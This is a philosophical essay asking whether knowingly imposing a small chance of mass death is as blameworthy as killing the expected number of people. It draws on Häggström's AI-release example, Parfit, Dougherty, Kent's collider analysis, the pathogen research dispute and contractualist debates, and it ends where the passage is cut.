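# Whether a contributor's expected deaths carry the blame of actual killing

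## What are expected deaths, and what is being claimed about them?

In August 2025, the Swedish mathematical statistician Olle Häggström asked in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* what chance of human extinction would be tolerable when releasing a new AI model, and considered one in a million. With 8 billion people alive, that chance comes to 8,000 deaths on average, which he called "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". Anyone who poisoned 8,000 people would be a mass murderer. The ethics of risk, the part of moral philosophy that deals with acts that might harm people, covers whether someone who knowingly creates the one-in-a-million chance is as much to blame.

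Sven Ove Hansson, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), describes an old division of labour in which moral philosophers assessed acts with definite results and left probabilities to decision theory, the study of rational choice. He doubts that this division works. In his example, dropping a brick from a high building onto somebody below is morally different from dropping it without first checking whether anybody is there, and it is not obvious that a calculation with probabilities can express the difference.

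### The number and the claim

The expected deaths of an act are the number of deaths each possible outcome would bring, multiplied by the probability of that outcome and summed:

expected deaths = (probability of outcome 1 × deaths in outcome 1) + (probability of outcome 2 × deaths in outcome 2) + …

Häggström's model has two outcomes, everyone dying and nobody dying, so the sum is 0.000001 × 8,000,000,000 + 0.999999 × 0 = 8,000. Risk analysts often call this quantity "the risk". Hansson traces that usage to the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 report on nuclear accidents, and notes that some analysts now accept no other meaning of the word.

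The figure of 8,000 is an average, and no outcome of the gamble kills 8,000 people. If a million planets like ours each took the gamble once, about one would lose its whole population, which is an average of about 8,000 deaths per planet. The figure also depends on whose deaths are counted, and here only people now alive are included. Häggström reports an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that 10 million billion people could still live on Earth in the future. If that number replaces the present population, the same one-in-a-million chance gives 10 billion expected deaths.

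The equivalence claim turns the number into a verdict on a person: imposing a risk with *n* expected deaths is as blameworthy as killing *n* people, other things equal. (Häggström does not make this claim, and he is wary even of letting the expected value settle whether the risk is permissible, since multiplying tiny probabilities by huge losses is a disputed practice.)

"Other things equal" in that sentence means that the two agents have the same motives, the same understanding of what they are doing, the same freedom to do otherwise and the same excuses, if any. For someone who runs a risk to save money, a better match than a poisoner who hates his victims is a factory owner who knows that a discharge will kill 8,000 people downstream, has nothing against any of them, and opens the valve for the profit.

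The phrase "killing *n* people" also needs a definition. Suppose the one-in-a-million gamble goes wrong and everyone dies. The agent has then killed 8 billion people through an act with 8,000 expected deaths, so the claim seems to assign both the blame of killing 8,000 people and the blame of killing 8 billion. This conflict disappears if "killing *n* people" means killing them through an act that the agent knew would kill them. The gambler then carries the blame of 8,000 knowing killings whether everyone lives or dies. Some people will find it stranger that the blame doesn't rise if everyone dies than that it doesn't fall if everyone lives.

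### Four ways to reach 8,000

Four cases, each with 8,000 expected deaths, help test the claim. In Named victims, an agent kills 8,000 people whose identities she knows. In Drawn victims, she kills 8,000 people picked by a fair lottery from the 8 billion alive. In Scattered risk, she exposes each of the 8 billion to an independent one-in-a-million chance of death. In Single gamble, she takes a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion together. In each case, she seeks the same modest gain and wants nobody to die.

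The last three enlarge a sequence of thought experiments that Otsuka devised in *Risking life and limb* (2015) and Steuwer extended in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (2021). A government must avert a disaster, either by a measure that makes one man in Florida lose a leg or by one that endangers forty million Californians. The second measure has one expected death in every version. In one version, a roulette wheel in the sky drops a ball that kills exactly one Californian. In another, guns point at all of them, each with an independent one-in-forty-million chance of firing. Steuwer adds a version in which a gas has a one-in-forty-million chance of turning toxic and killing the whole state.

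In Drawn victims, each person's risk beforehand is 8,000 divided by 8 billion, or one in a million. Everyone faces the same risk in Scattered risk and Single gamble, where it is imposed directly. In Named victims, the total risk is the same, but 8,000 people face certain death and everyone else faces no risk.

The number who actually die is exactly 8,000 in Named victims and Drawn victims, but it varies a little in Scattered risk. For independent chances, the variance is the number of people times the probability of death times the probability of survival, which here is just under 8,000. The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is the square root of that, about 89. The toll would fall between 7,825 and 8,175 roughly nineteen times in twenty. The probability that nobody dies is about e to the power of −8,000, which as a decimal has more than 3,400 zeros between the point and the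 first nonzero digit.

When a risk is spread over many people, a larger expected toll makes it less likely that nobody dies. With guns aimed at forty million Californians and one expected death, there is a 37 per cent chance that nobody dies, and Steuwer puts the chance of two or more deaths at 26 per cent. If the expected toll is 8,000 and the risk is scattered over the whole world, the agent can be as sure as she is of anything that thousands of people will die as a result. In Single gamble, by contrast, nobody is hurt 999,999 times in a million, and the standard deviation is about 8 million deaths, a thousand times the average.

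| Case | Each person's risk beforehand | Number who die | Standard deviation | Chance that nobody dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named victims | certain death for 8,000, none for the rest | exactly 8,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Drawn victims | one in a million | exactly 8,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Scattered risk | one in a million | about 8,000 | about 89 | practically 0 |
| Single gamble | one in a million | almost certainly none, otherwise 8 billion | about 8 million | 99.9999% |

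If the equivalence claim is true, the four agents are equally blameworthy. A single good reason to blame one more than another, with motive and knowledge held fixed, would refute the claim.

Philosophers disagree about which columns of the table matter, and much of the disagreement has been within contractualism, the family of theories on which an act is permissible only if the agent could justify it to each person it affects. On the ex ante view, one judges a risky act by the prospects it gives each person before anyone knows the outcome. Rüger's *On Ex Ante Contractualism* sets out and attacks a version in which the strongest individual claim decides, and a claim's strength depends on what the person could expect from the policy in advance. Everybody in Drawn victims, Scattered risk and Single gamble faces the same one-in-a-million risk, so nobody has a stronger complaint in one case than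 in another. On the ex post view, one judges the act by the complaints people would have once the outcome is settled. Drawn victims is then certain to produce 8,000 people with a complaint against being killed, whoever they turn out to be, while Single gamble will most likely produce none.

### Four judgements in one word

Someone who says that the gambler "is to blame for 8,000 deaths" might mean any of several things. They might be judging how bad the prospect is, given the possible outcomes and their probabilities. They might be judging how wrong the act is, meaning whether she should have refrained and how serious it was that she did not. They might be judging how blameworthy she is, meaning how far resentment, censure or guilt is fitting given what she knew, intended and could have done. Or they might be asserting, as a matter of fact, that she has killed people.

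Expected deaths bear most directly on how bad a prospect is. Even if all four prospects are equally bad because their expected deaths are equal, very little follows about whether anyone has acted wrongly or is blameworthy. An asteroid with a one-in-a-million chance of striking the Earth and killing everyone is as bad a prospect as Single gamble, but no one has done anything wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on blame makes a similar point about earthquakes and mosquitoes, which can be "to blame" for a bad result in the sense of having caused it but can never be blameworthy. On most accounts, blameworthiness requires an agent who can reflect and decide, who had control over what she did, and who was not innocently ignorant of the consequences.

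Adding an agent does not settle the matter either. Two people might each create Single gamble, one because every other option open to her carried a larger risk of the same catastrophe, the other to save a little money. The first may have done what she ought to do and the second plainly has not, even though the prospects are identical.

Wrongness and blameworthiness are also distinct. Erin Kelly, in *What is an excuse* (2018), treats blame as pointing to moral unreliability in a person's character or dispositions, and does not reduce judgements of wrongdoing to judgements of blame. In *Risky Killing* (2017), Lazar describes Allie, a demolition worker who thinks it 80 per cent likely that an innocent person is inside a building, blows it up anyway, and kills a man called Bruce. If someone had drugged Allie without her knowledge and the drug had made her reckless, Lazar holds that her act would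 be just as wrong but that she would probably be blameless. In another variant, Allie is sober and equally reckless, but the building is empty and there was never any chance that someone would be inside. Lazar holds that she is then blameworthy although she has wronged nobody.

The example of the drugged Allie is less open to dispute than that of the sober Allie. Most philosophers accept that a person can do wrong and be blameless. Blame without wrongdoing is more disputed, and a critic could answer that the sober Allie did act wrongly because she did something she believed would probably kill someone, even if she wronged no particular person. Lazar grants that the two assessments often go together, because how much we blame people depends partly on how gravely they have acted, but the cases rule out inferring one directly from the other.

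Whether an agent has killed can vary while everything in her mind stays the same. If two agents create Single gamble with the same beliefs and motives, and the gamble goes wrong for only one of them, that agent has killed 8 billion people and the other has killed nobody. In Named victims and Drawn victims the agent has certainly killed, in Scattered risk she has all but certainly killed, and in Single gamble she almost certainly has not. So a person who objects that the gambler "isn't a killer" is probably right, but has not yet answered the equivalence claim, which is about how blameworthy she is. A defender of that claim still has to explain how equal numbers of expected deaths lead to equal blame.

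### Whose probability?

The phrase "one in a million" is ambiguous, which affects all the claims about expected deaths. Lazar distinguishes the agent's own probability, which is her degree of belief, from the probability that her evidence supports, and both of these from objective chance, a feature of the world that does not depend on what anybody thinks, like the half-life of carbon-14. In another of his variants, these probabilities differ. Allie hears a sound from the building that any normal person would take for a human cry. She sincerely takes it for the call of a bushbaby, a small primate that sounds like a screaming human, although she is in central London and nowhere near the zoo. Her own probability that someone is inside stays low, while her evidence supports a high one. If Bruce is in fact inside, the objective chance that the explosion will kill him may be high whatever she believes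 or ought to believe.

An act therefore has up to three totals of expected deaths, one for each kind of probability. Lazar similarly distinguishes between an act's being wrong given all the facts, given the agent's evidence, and given her beliefs. An assessment of blame naturally starts with the agent's own probability, because innocent ignorance excuses. Her evidence also matters when she should have known better.

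Who is at risk also depends on whether risk is understood in terms of evidence or chance. In the first of a sequence of cases that Steuwer discusses, a dust cloud will kill exactly one Californian, who has a certain genetic predisposition that nobody can identify. On the evidence, every resident has a one in forty million risk of dying, but in terms of chance, one resident is certain to die and the others are safe. To avoid the same ambiguity, the lottery in Drawn victims has to be truly chancy and take place after the agent has acted. If the draw had taken place the day before and the list were in a sealed envelope, "one in a million" would describe only what people knew, and 8,000 of them would already be facing certain death. In all four cases, the risks are real, the evidence reveals them, and the agent believes what the evidence supports.

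Outside thought experiments, nobody has such exact numbers. Häggström compares the release of OpenAI's GPT-5, then still to come, with a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge at a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver's risk is known because it is part of the story. Häggström writes that no reliable estimates exist for new AI models, and he accepts that his own view, that current risks are well into double-digit percentages, is open to challenge. A figure for one person would also require an estimate of their marginal contribution, which is the difference their participation makes to the probability of the outcome. So every number given for an individual here, including the 8,000, is assumed for the sake of argument and is not an estimate of what any actual person has done.

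## Why think a small chance of many deaths is as wrong as the expected number of killings?

Two acts with equal expected deaths are equally wrong only if probability and number of deaths trade off exactly, so that a million times as many victims offsets a chance a million times smaller. A defender of the equivalence claim therefore has to show that very small chances count at all, and that they count in strict proportion to their size. The first is fairly easy to show, and most of the argument has been about the second. Even after establishing both, the defender would still have to show that equally wrong acts are equally blameworthy.

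### Parfit's nuclear engineer

In *Correspondence*, a short letter to the journal *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, the British philosopher Derek Parfit (1981) argued that small chances count. He was answering writers who thought that an act utilitarian, who tries to maximise expected benefit, should ignore tiny chances and so has no reason to vote. He took an estimate that one vote has a 1 in 100 million chance of deciding an American presidential election. There were 200 million Americans, so the expected benefit of voting for the better candidate is the average benefit per American × 200 million ÷ 100 million, or twice the average benefit. Voting is worthwhile if that exceeds the burden on the voter and others.

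Parfit then turned to fatal accidents. Worrying about a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person may be irrational. But he wrote that most of us don't believe it would be irrational for a nuclear engineer to worry about the same chance of killing a million people, and that if we are wrong, somebody needs to show it.

The engineer's risk comes to exactly one expected death. If the equivalence claim is true, an engineer who knowingly left the fault in place to save a little money would be as blameworthy as one who saved the same amount by doing something she knew would kill one person. Parfit claims nothing this strong in his letter, where he needed to show only that the chance deserves some thought.

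Three years later, Parfit (1984) went further in *Reasons and Persons*, listing the neglect of small chances among five "mistakes in moral mathematics". He extended the example from one engineer to all nuclear engineers. Suppose they all ignored chances of one in a million or less, and each component in a reactor had a one-in-a-million chance of failing catastrophically on any given day. A hundred reactors with a thousand such components each would run the risk a million times in ten days, and the chance of at least one catastrophe in that time would be about 63 per cent. Parfit concluded that we should include each tiny chance in the calculation at its actual value.

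That is close to proportionality, since a calculation of expected benefit weights each outcome by its probability. But it is advice about what to do, and Parfit addressed it to altruists and to consequentialists, who judge acts by their consequences. Both groups can follow it without accepting anything about blame. In his voting example, if the better candidate would bring the average American $100, a vote has an expected benefit of $200, which is a good reason to spend half an hour at a polling station. Hardly anyone would give the voter as much credit as a person who handed $200 to strangers. Perhaps we should, but credit does not obviously scale with expected value as reasons for action do, and blame may be more like credit than like reasons for action.

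Parfit admitted that his defence of small chances is stronger than his defence of small effects. One can plausibly claim that a benefit too small to notice is no benefit, but a very small chance is still a chance.

### The argument from repetition

The example of the reactor components suggests how to argue that small chances of death count in proportion to their size, and not only that they count. If an agent imposes a small risk of death on others often enough, she can be nearly certain that somebody will die, and the proportion of times that someone does will be close to the probability of death each time.

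Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, used this idea to argue against the belief that one premature death is worse than any number of people having a moderate headache for a day. His first premise is that it is better for one person to die than for five million people each to incur a one-in-a-million risk of dying. His second is that it is better for five million people each to incur that risk than for each of them to have the headache. If "better than" is transitive (if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C), it follows that one death is better than five million headaches.

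For the first premise, Norcross imagined a deadly gas that somebody can direct either to kill one person for certain or to expose five million people to the small risk. The second option has five expected deaths and a less than 1 per cent chance of killing nobody. For the second premise, he imagined five million people each driving to the pharmacy for a painkiller, a trip that is slightly dangerous but perfectly sensible.

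The premise about the gas is weaker than the equivalence claim, though the two sound very similar. It compares five expected deaths with one certain death, so someone who thought a risked death counts for only a third of a certain one could accept it. Norcross also argues only about which outcomes are better, and many of the philosophers he wanted to persuade deny that ranking outcomes can settle what a person may do.

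Dougherty (2013), in *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance*, rebuilt the argument for those philosophers using two principles that most people find attractive. Many-Few forbids giving small benefits to many people instead of saving someone else's life. Risk Tolerance allows exposing a person to a negligible risk of death in order to give that same person a small benefit, as when someone drives a friend to the airport to spare her the subway, or serves a guest raw fish. In Dougherty's case, a victim has swallowed poison that will give him a headache and then kill him. One antidote is certain to save his life but won't cure the headache. The other will do both unless it fails completely, which has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening and would leave him to die.

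1. A rescuer may bring the chancy antidote to one victim. (Risk Tolerance)
2. If she may bring it to one victim, she may bring it to any sequence of victims, one after another.
3. So she may bring it to any sequence of victims.
4. If the sequence is long enough, it is nearly certain that about one victim in a billion will die and the rest will lose their headaches. (The law of large numbers)
5. So she may make that pattern of deaths and cures nearly certain.
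6. So she may make it nearly certain that, for each life she fails to save, she cures 999,999,999 headaches.
7. If it is wrong to bring about a pattern of benefits and deaths, it is wrong to make that pattern nearly certain.
8. So she may cure 999,999,999 headaches instead of saving one life.

The last line contradicts Many-Few. Dougherty takes no stance on which principle to reject, and says he would like someone to find a way to keep both.

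A defender of equivalence can use two pieces of this. One is step 7. In Scattered risk the agent makes it practically certain that thousands of people will die, so if killing 8,000 people by lottery is wrong, step 7 counts strongly against excusing her because each person's risk was small. (It covers whether she acts wrongly. It doesn't cover how wrongly.)

The other part of the argument is Dougherty's defence of step 2. Parfit wrote that we can usually ignore a very small chance, except where it affects very many people or will be taken very many times. So he might allow one dose and forbid a billion. Dougherty thinks this gets risk wrong, and compares it to worrying, on leaving the house, that one has left the gas on. People tend to think that it is fine not to go back this once, but not to make a habit of it. If the risks are independent, however, whether to go back on Tuesday depends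 only on Tuesday's risk and inconvenience. If the sum of the conveniences is not worth the sum of the risks, then no single convenience is worth its own risk. Each risk therefore counts the same, and a billion of them count a billion times as much as one.

One can argue that the blame for risking someone's death is roughly proportional to the risk. Suppose an agent exposes 8 billion people, one at a time, to a one-in-a-million chance of death, for some small gain each time. She knows throughout that about 8,000 of them will die. It is hard to see why she should be much less blameworthy than someone who kills 8,000 people chosen by lottery for the same total gain. Her acts are all alike, so each should carry an equal share of the blame, or about a millionth of the blame for a killing.

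The weak step is dividing up the blame, which assumes that the blame for a series of acts is the sum of the blame for each. Neither Norcross nor Dougherty claims this. Dougherty does link risk to blame, to block a way out of his puzzle. If the world is deterministic, driving a friend to the airport may carry no objective chance of death, so one might reject Risk Tolerance for objective chances without condemning the driver. He answers that blame depends on a person's evidence. Alf, who puts sugar from a sealed packet into someone's tea, is blameless even if the packet contains an untraceable poison. Dougherty's principle is that a person is blameworthy for taking a risk of a certain size, as judged on her evidence, if and only if she would not be permitted to take an objective risk of that size. This principle determines whether someone is to blame, but not how much.

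Kirkpatrick (2017), in *Permissibility and the Aggregation of Risks*, rejects the argument at step 2, which he finds ambiguous. On the narrow reading, if each dose is permissible, then the first is permissible, the second is permissible, and so on, which is trivially true. On the wide reading, if each dose is permissible, then it is permissible to give all of them. The argument requires the wide reading, but permissions do not generally combine in this way. Someone who has promised to leave one of two biscuits for a friend may eat either biscuit but not both. Kirkpatrick accepts the general lesson that several permissible acts may add up to an impermissible larger act. Risks can also add up. If each shot from a gun has a 1 in 4 chance of causing serious harm, firing once at each of two people gives a 44 per cent chance of seriously harming at least one.

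Dougherty would reply that the biscuits affect each other and independent risks don't. If a late dose is wrong, a man with a headache loses his cure because of what the rescuer did for strangers years before, which is odd. Kirkpatrick can answer that the whole course of action is wrong even if no single dose is. I suspect few people have firm intuitions about whether a person can do wrong by following a policy without doing wrong in any act that carries it out.

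If Kirkpatrick is right, a deadly policy may be blameworthy even though every act within it is blameless. In that case, we can't divide the blame for 8,000 killings among the acts, because none of them carries any. The agent in Single gamble is still blameworthy, because endangering everyone alive for a modest gain is not the kind of negligible risk that Risk Tolerance was meant to allow. But we can no longer use repetition to measure how blameworthy she is.

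In another paper, Lazar argues that the intuitions behind the puzzle can all be true: saving a life matters more than averting any number of headaches, averting enough headaches can matter more than averting a small enough risk of death, and people may keep running such risks even though some will end in deaths. Strict proportionality rules out this combination. If a thousand headaches outweigh a one-in-a-billion risk of death, and a death weighs a billion times as much as that risk, then a trillion headaches outweigh a death. So anyone who bases the equivalence claim on proportional weights, and weighs benefits in the same way, must give up Many-Few.

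### Repeating an extinction

Dougherty restricts his argument to risks that are independent in two ways. Whether one victim dies must not change how bad another's death is, and exposing one person to a risk must not change the risk to the next. He illustrates the first restriction with the last two males of a species, whose deaths together would be worse than the sum of the two, and the second with a small lifeboat that becomes more likely to sink with each child who boards. Single gamble breaks both restrictions, because either everybody dies or nobody does, and if everybody dies there is nobody left to carry on.

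Suppose an agent plans to take the gamble a million times, each time with an independent one-in-a-million chance of extinction. The chance of extinction at some point is 1 − 0.999999^1,000,000, or about 63 per cent, and extinction would end the series. Leaving births aside, the plan's expected death toll is 63 per cent of 8 billion, about 5.1 billion, and the expected number of gambles she takes is about 632,000. Dividing the first by the second still gives 8,000 expected deaths for each gamble actually taken. But the series can only end with no deaths or with 8 billion, so on a single planet the deaths per gamble can't settle at 8,000 the way the death rate among the poison victims settles at one in a billion as the number of doses grows.

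A defender can instead imagine the repetitions happening on other planets, where the average does come to about 8,000 deaths each. Dougherty's remarks about the gas seem to support this move, because if only the risk on this occasion matters, it should not matter that further occasions are impossible.

But the same remarks remove the reason for looking at the long run. If only this occasion matters, an average over imaginary planets adds no fact about the agent's act. In Scattered risk, the act itself provides the long run, because its 8 billion independent risks are enough for the law of large numbers to apply. Repetition therefore supports treating Scattered risk like Drawn victims much better than it supports treating Single gamble like either. A better argument for condemning the gambler equally is that every person faces the same one-in-a-million risk in all three cases, which is what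 matters on the ex ante view.

### Two disputes about research

Scientists have argued over work that might have killed very large numbers of people, and some of them expressed the danger as a number of expected deaths.

In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2000) examined the safety case for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator at Brookhaven in the United States. One speculative fear was that it might create a "killer strangelet", a lump of exotic matter that would convert ordinary matter on contact until it had consumed the Earth. Two groups of physicists used evidence from similar collisions in nature to estimate an upper limit on the probability. Dar and colleagues used the observed rate of exploding stars and concluded that the chance of a rapid catastrophe over the collider's ten-year life was below 2 in 100 million. Busza and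 colleagues used the Moon's survival, and their most cautious assumptions allowed a chance of up to about 1 in 100,000.

There were 6 billion people alive then, so the first limit allows up to 120 expected deaths and the second up to 60,000. Kent thought the authorities would clearly never have approved a collider certain to kill 120 people, so a limit of 2 in 100 million could not by itself show that the machine was acceptable. Alvaro de Rujula, who led a safety panel at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, called it "absurd" to multiply the limit by the world's population.

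The 120 is an upper limit, and nobody estimated that the collider would kill 120 people on average. Kent stresses that both analyses are consistent with a risk of zero, and that the risk is exactly zero if current physical theory is correct. Busza and colleagues thought the theoretical arguments were enough without any limit drawn from the Moon. Kent was addressing what that limit could prove on its own.

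He also found a mistake in Dar and colleagues' inference that the collider would be safe to run for 500 million years, or 50 million periods of ten years. If the risk in each period were at the limit of 2 in 100 million, the chance of destroying the Earth at some point would be about 63 per cent, so the limit can't support their claim.

Kent's historical example is closer to a personal decision. The physicist Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, reportedly said that he would not have gone ahead with the first bomb tests if the chance of a global catastrophe had been greater than three in a million. The worry was that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. With roughly 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a three in a million chance of killing everyone is about 7,000 expected deaths, close to the figure in Single gamble. Hans Bethe, who worked on the problem at the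 time, told Kent through an intermediary that the number was "far, far too large" and that Compton had probably made it up. Kent remarks that if the interviewer had misreported Compton, Compton would surely have wanted to defend himself against the charge of unwisely gambling with humanity's future, which is a charge of recklessness and doesn't specify a number of killings. About the collider, Kent criticises the physicists for poor reasoning about risk, and his policy proposals are to agree limits in advance and to use reviewers with no stake in the experiment.

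The dispute over pathogens involved much larger figures. In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), Lipsitch and Inglesby objected to experiments that make dangerous influenza viruses more transmissible. According to their corrected calculation in *Erratum for Lipsitch and Inglesby* (2015), one year of such work in one high-containment laboratory might have a 0.01 to 0.1 per cent chance of killing between 20 million and 1.6 billion people. Multiplying the low figures gives 2,000 expected deaths per laboratory-year, and multiplying the high figures gives 1.6 million.

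The virologist Ron Fouchier disputed the inputs, calculating that a laboratory-acquired infection would occur less than once in a million years. Klotz (2015) attacks this figure in *Detailed response to Fouchier's criticism of my mBio comments*, but his main complaint is that Fouchier never addressed his own calculation of potential fatalities. Even if every such infection started a pandemic of the size that Lipsitch and Inglesby feared, Fouchier's rate would put the expected toll below 20 deaths a year at the low end and below 1,600 at the high end, and lower still if some infections died out. Depending on whose inputs one accepts, the expected toll of the same work ranges from a handful of deaths to more than a million. Applying an equivalence claim to a real virologist would leave the equivalent number of killings just as uncertain.

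Lipsitch and Inglesby used their figures to call for a moratorium until there was a credible process for assessing the risks, and wrote that they strongly supported research on dangerous pathogens in general. *The Ethics of Biosafety Considerations in Gain-of-Function Research* (Evans, Lipsitch and Levinson, 2015) proposed an ethical framework for evaluating the experiments. These conclusions are about which research should go ahead. Kent comes closest to treating expected deaths as equivalent to killings, since he holds that a risk is acceptable only if the same number of certain deaths would be, but his test is for approving experiments. A government that opens a motorway can predict that people will die on it, and may even weigh those deaths against other costs, yet no one thinks the minister is as blameworthy as a killer. Much of the reason is that the motorway brings benefits and drivers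 choose to use it. Still, the example shows that a policymaker can count expected deaths fully when choosing a policy and leave the question of blame open.

### Ignoring tiny probabilities

De Rujula's "absurd" resembles a respectable philosophical strategy, which Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, calls "discounting": ignoring possibilities that are sufficiently improbable. Discounting is attractive because it could help absolutist moral theories, which forbid certain acts whatever the benefits, deal with risk. Nearly everything a person does has some chance of killing an innocent bystander, so these theories struggle to give guidance unless sufficiently small chances can be ignored. And if one in a million is small enough to ignore, the agent in Single gamble has done nothing to worry about.

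Parfit's reactor example is a standard objection to ignoring risks below some threshold. Engineers who ignore every one-in-a-million chance of failure will build a reactor that soon explodes, and anyone can get a large risk under the threshold by dividing it into small enough parts.

A discounter also has to decide what counts as one possibility. In Scattered risk, each person's death has a probability of one in a million. If the agent may ignore each of those probabilities, she may ignore all of them, although it is practically certain that thousands of people will die. Considering total outcomes instead does not solve the problem by itself, because the chance that exactly 8,000 people die is only about 0.4 per cent, and the chance that the dead are any particular 8,000 people is far smaller. She gets a sensible answer only if she groups the outcomes together as "thousands of people die",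 so whether she may go ahead depends on how she groups them.

One in a million, about the chance of tossing twenty heads in a row, is not very small by the standards of people who manage risks. Kent cites British guidelines for radioactive waste that require operators to keep reducing the risk of serious harm until it is below one in a million per year, where an accident would typically kill fewer than ten people. He calculates that a consistent policy would have to treat any risk above 10^−15 per year as unacceptable if the harm were the death of everybody. A single one-in-a-million gamble with everyone's life exceeds that limit by a factor of a billion.

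Some people would accept a man-made risk of extinction if it is small relative to the natural risks. Kent puts the yearly chance that an asteroid wipes us out at between one in a hundred million and one in a billion, so the gambler fails this test as well. Kent thinks the test is a poor one, since an industry that killed 10,000 people a year without their consent would get little sympathy for pointing out that many more die of natural causes.

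Counting every chance at full weight has its own cost, which philosophers call fanaticism. The version for losses, which Russell calls negative fanaticism, is that for any finite loss and any probability above zero, however small, there is some larger finite loss such that suffering the first for certain is better than facing the second with that probability. The equivalence claim has a counterpart for blame. Take any massacre and any probability, and there is some number of potential victims for which imposing that probability is more blameworthy than carrying out the massacre. A one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction is only 0.008 expected deaths among people now alive. If one counts Bostrom's 10 million billion future people, it becomes 10,000, and an agent who raised the risk by that much would be worse than the poisoner of 8,000. (One can resist this particular example by denying that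 people who are never born have been killed.)

Häggström's caution about expected values applies here, because the reasoning starts to resemble Pascal's Wager, the argument that any chance of an infinite reward in heaven outweighs any sacrifice a religious life requires. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, defends a decision theory that rejects fanaticism, and finds that the conviction against fanaticism grows stronger with reflection. But Beckstead and Thomas (2020) show in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* that every theory of uncertain prospects has one of three unpleasant features: it recommends risking enormous gains at any odds for still greater ones, it recommends giving up enormous gains to prevent a tiny increase in risk, or it denies that "better than" is transitive.

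If the equivalence claim applies to every probability and every number of victims, it leads to fanatical verdicts on people who have done almost nothing. A version restricted to probabilities that engineers and regulators already take seriously avoids those verdicts and still covers Single gamble, but its defender has to explain where the restriction comes from.

### Risk aversion

Kent argues that expected deaths understate how bad a small risk of catastrophe is, whereas the discussion so far might suggest that 8,000 is too harsh a figure for the gambler.

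Kent takes two principles from the analysis of risk. The first is that a risk-averse community regards a gamble as at least as bad as the average of its outcomes, which is why people buy insurance although they lose money on average. The second is that *N* deaths are at least *N* times as bad as one. Kent concludes that a 2 in 100 million chance of killing 6 billion people is at least as bad as the certainty of killing 120. Strictly, the comparison with 120 deaths requires a slightly stronger assumption than the second principle, that each further death adds at least as much harm as the one before. This follows from the concave utility function Kent appeals to.

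The effect can be large. Suppose the badness of *n* deaths is *n* raised to the power *a*. If *a* is 1, Single gamble is exactly as bad as 8,000 certain deaths. To find the equivalent number for other values, one solves

*n*^*a* = 0.000001 × 8,000,000,000^*a*

With *a* = 1.1 the answer is about 28,000 certain deaths, and with *a* = 0.9 it is about 1,700. So a small departure from strict proportion in either direction changes the figure by a factor of three to five. Nobody knows the right value of *a*, or whether badness follows such a simple curve.

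The logic of insurance may not carry over to lives. Large financial losses hurt disproportionately because a second thousand dollars is worth less to most people than the first, but the 8-billionth person to die loses no more than the first did. If extinction is worse than the sum of its deaths, it must be because something else is lost too, and Kent mentions other species, the record of human culture, and all future generations. He asks whether it would be far worse if everybody died than if almost everybody did, supposing that the planet stayed fit for life. People who answer yes have much more reason than those who answer no to rank Single gamble below Scattered risk, even though the expected deaths are the same.

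Risk aversion therefore doesn't help a critic excuse the gambler, but it does count against exact equivalence, since it makes one act with 8,000 expected deaths worse than another. Many people also have the opposite preference. Given a choice between an act that will certainly kill one person and an act with a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a thousand, they would choose the second because it will probably kill nobody. The agent in Single gamble can honestly expect that nobody will die, while the agent in Drawn victims knows that 8,000 people will.

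## Should we judge a risk by each person's chance or by who ends up dead?

Anyone who judges acts by adding up expected deaths must treat Drawn victims and Single gamble alike. Contractualists don't add up harms across people, so they must decide whether people at risk can complain only about their own small chances of death, or whether the agent must also justify the act to whoever ends up dead. If people's complaints differ in strength across the four cases, equal expected deaths may not make the acts equally wrong, and a defender of the equivalence claim loses the most obvious argument for equal blame.

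### Complaints instead of sums

The best-known contractualist theory is T. M. Scanlon's, from *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). It holds that an act is wrong if every principle that would allow it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (2019) explains the rules for rejecting a principle. People may object only because of what the principle would do to them personally, not on behalf of a group or because the world would lose something valuable. It is also unreasonable to reject a principle because it burdens you if every alternative would burden somebody else much more. In practice, one finds the strongest personal complaint against each principle and picks the principle whose strongest complaint is weakest.

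To show why adding up different people's harms misleads, Scanlon describes a worker called Jones who is receiving extremely painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room. The only way to free him is to interrupt a World Cup match for about fifteen minutes. If annoyance adds up, enough viewers would outweigh his pain, but most people think that no number of viewers should. Contractualists explain this by pointing out that no viewer loses more than fifteen minutes of football, and that nobody suffers the viewers' total annoyance. They call this respecting the separateness of persons.

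Jones is certainly in pain and the viewers would certainly miss part of the match, so we can easily say how strong each complaint is. This is harder when people face only a risk of harm, and contractualists disagree about how to do it.

### Complaining about a chance

On the ex ante view, the strength of a person's complaint is the size of the possible harm multiplied by its probability, less whatever the person could expect to gain. Rahul Kumar, Aaron James and Johann Frick have all defended versions of it. Frick's main example is a virus that will kill a million children unless a government produces one of two vaccines. One vaccine is certain to save every child but will paralyse one of each child's legs. The other gives each child an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of dying and otherwise leaves the child unharmed. Most people would choose the risky vaccine even though about a thousand children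 will die. The ex ante view can explain this choice, because the risky vaccine gives every child better prospects.

Frick supports this by imagining that only one child, Clara, is ill. It would make sense to choose the risky vaccine for her, and if she died she would have no complaint about the choice. He asks why a child who dies among a million should have a stronger complaint than Clara. The only difference is that some other child would still have died if this one had been lucky. Counting that difference would strengthen one child's complaint with the misfortunes that other children suffer in other possible outcomes, which looks like the adding up of harms across people that contractualists reject.

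### Complaining about a death

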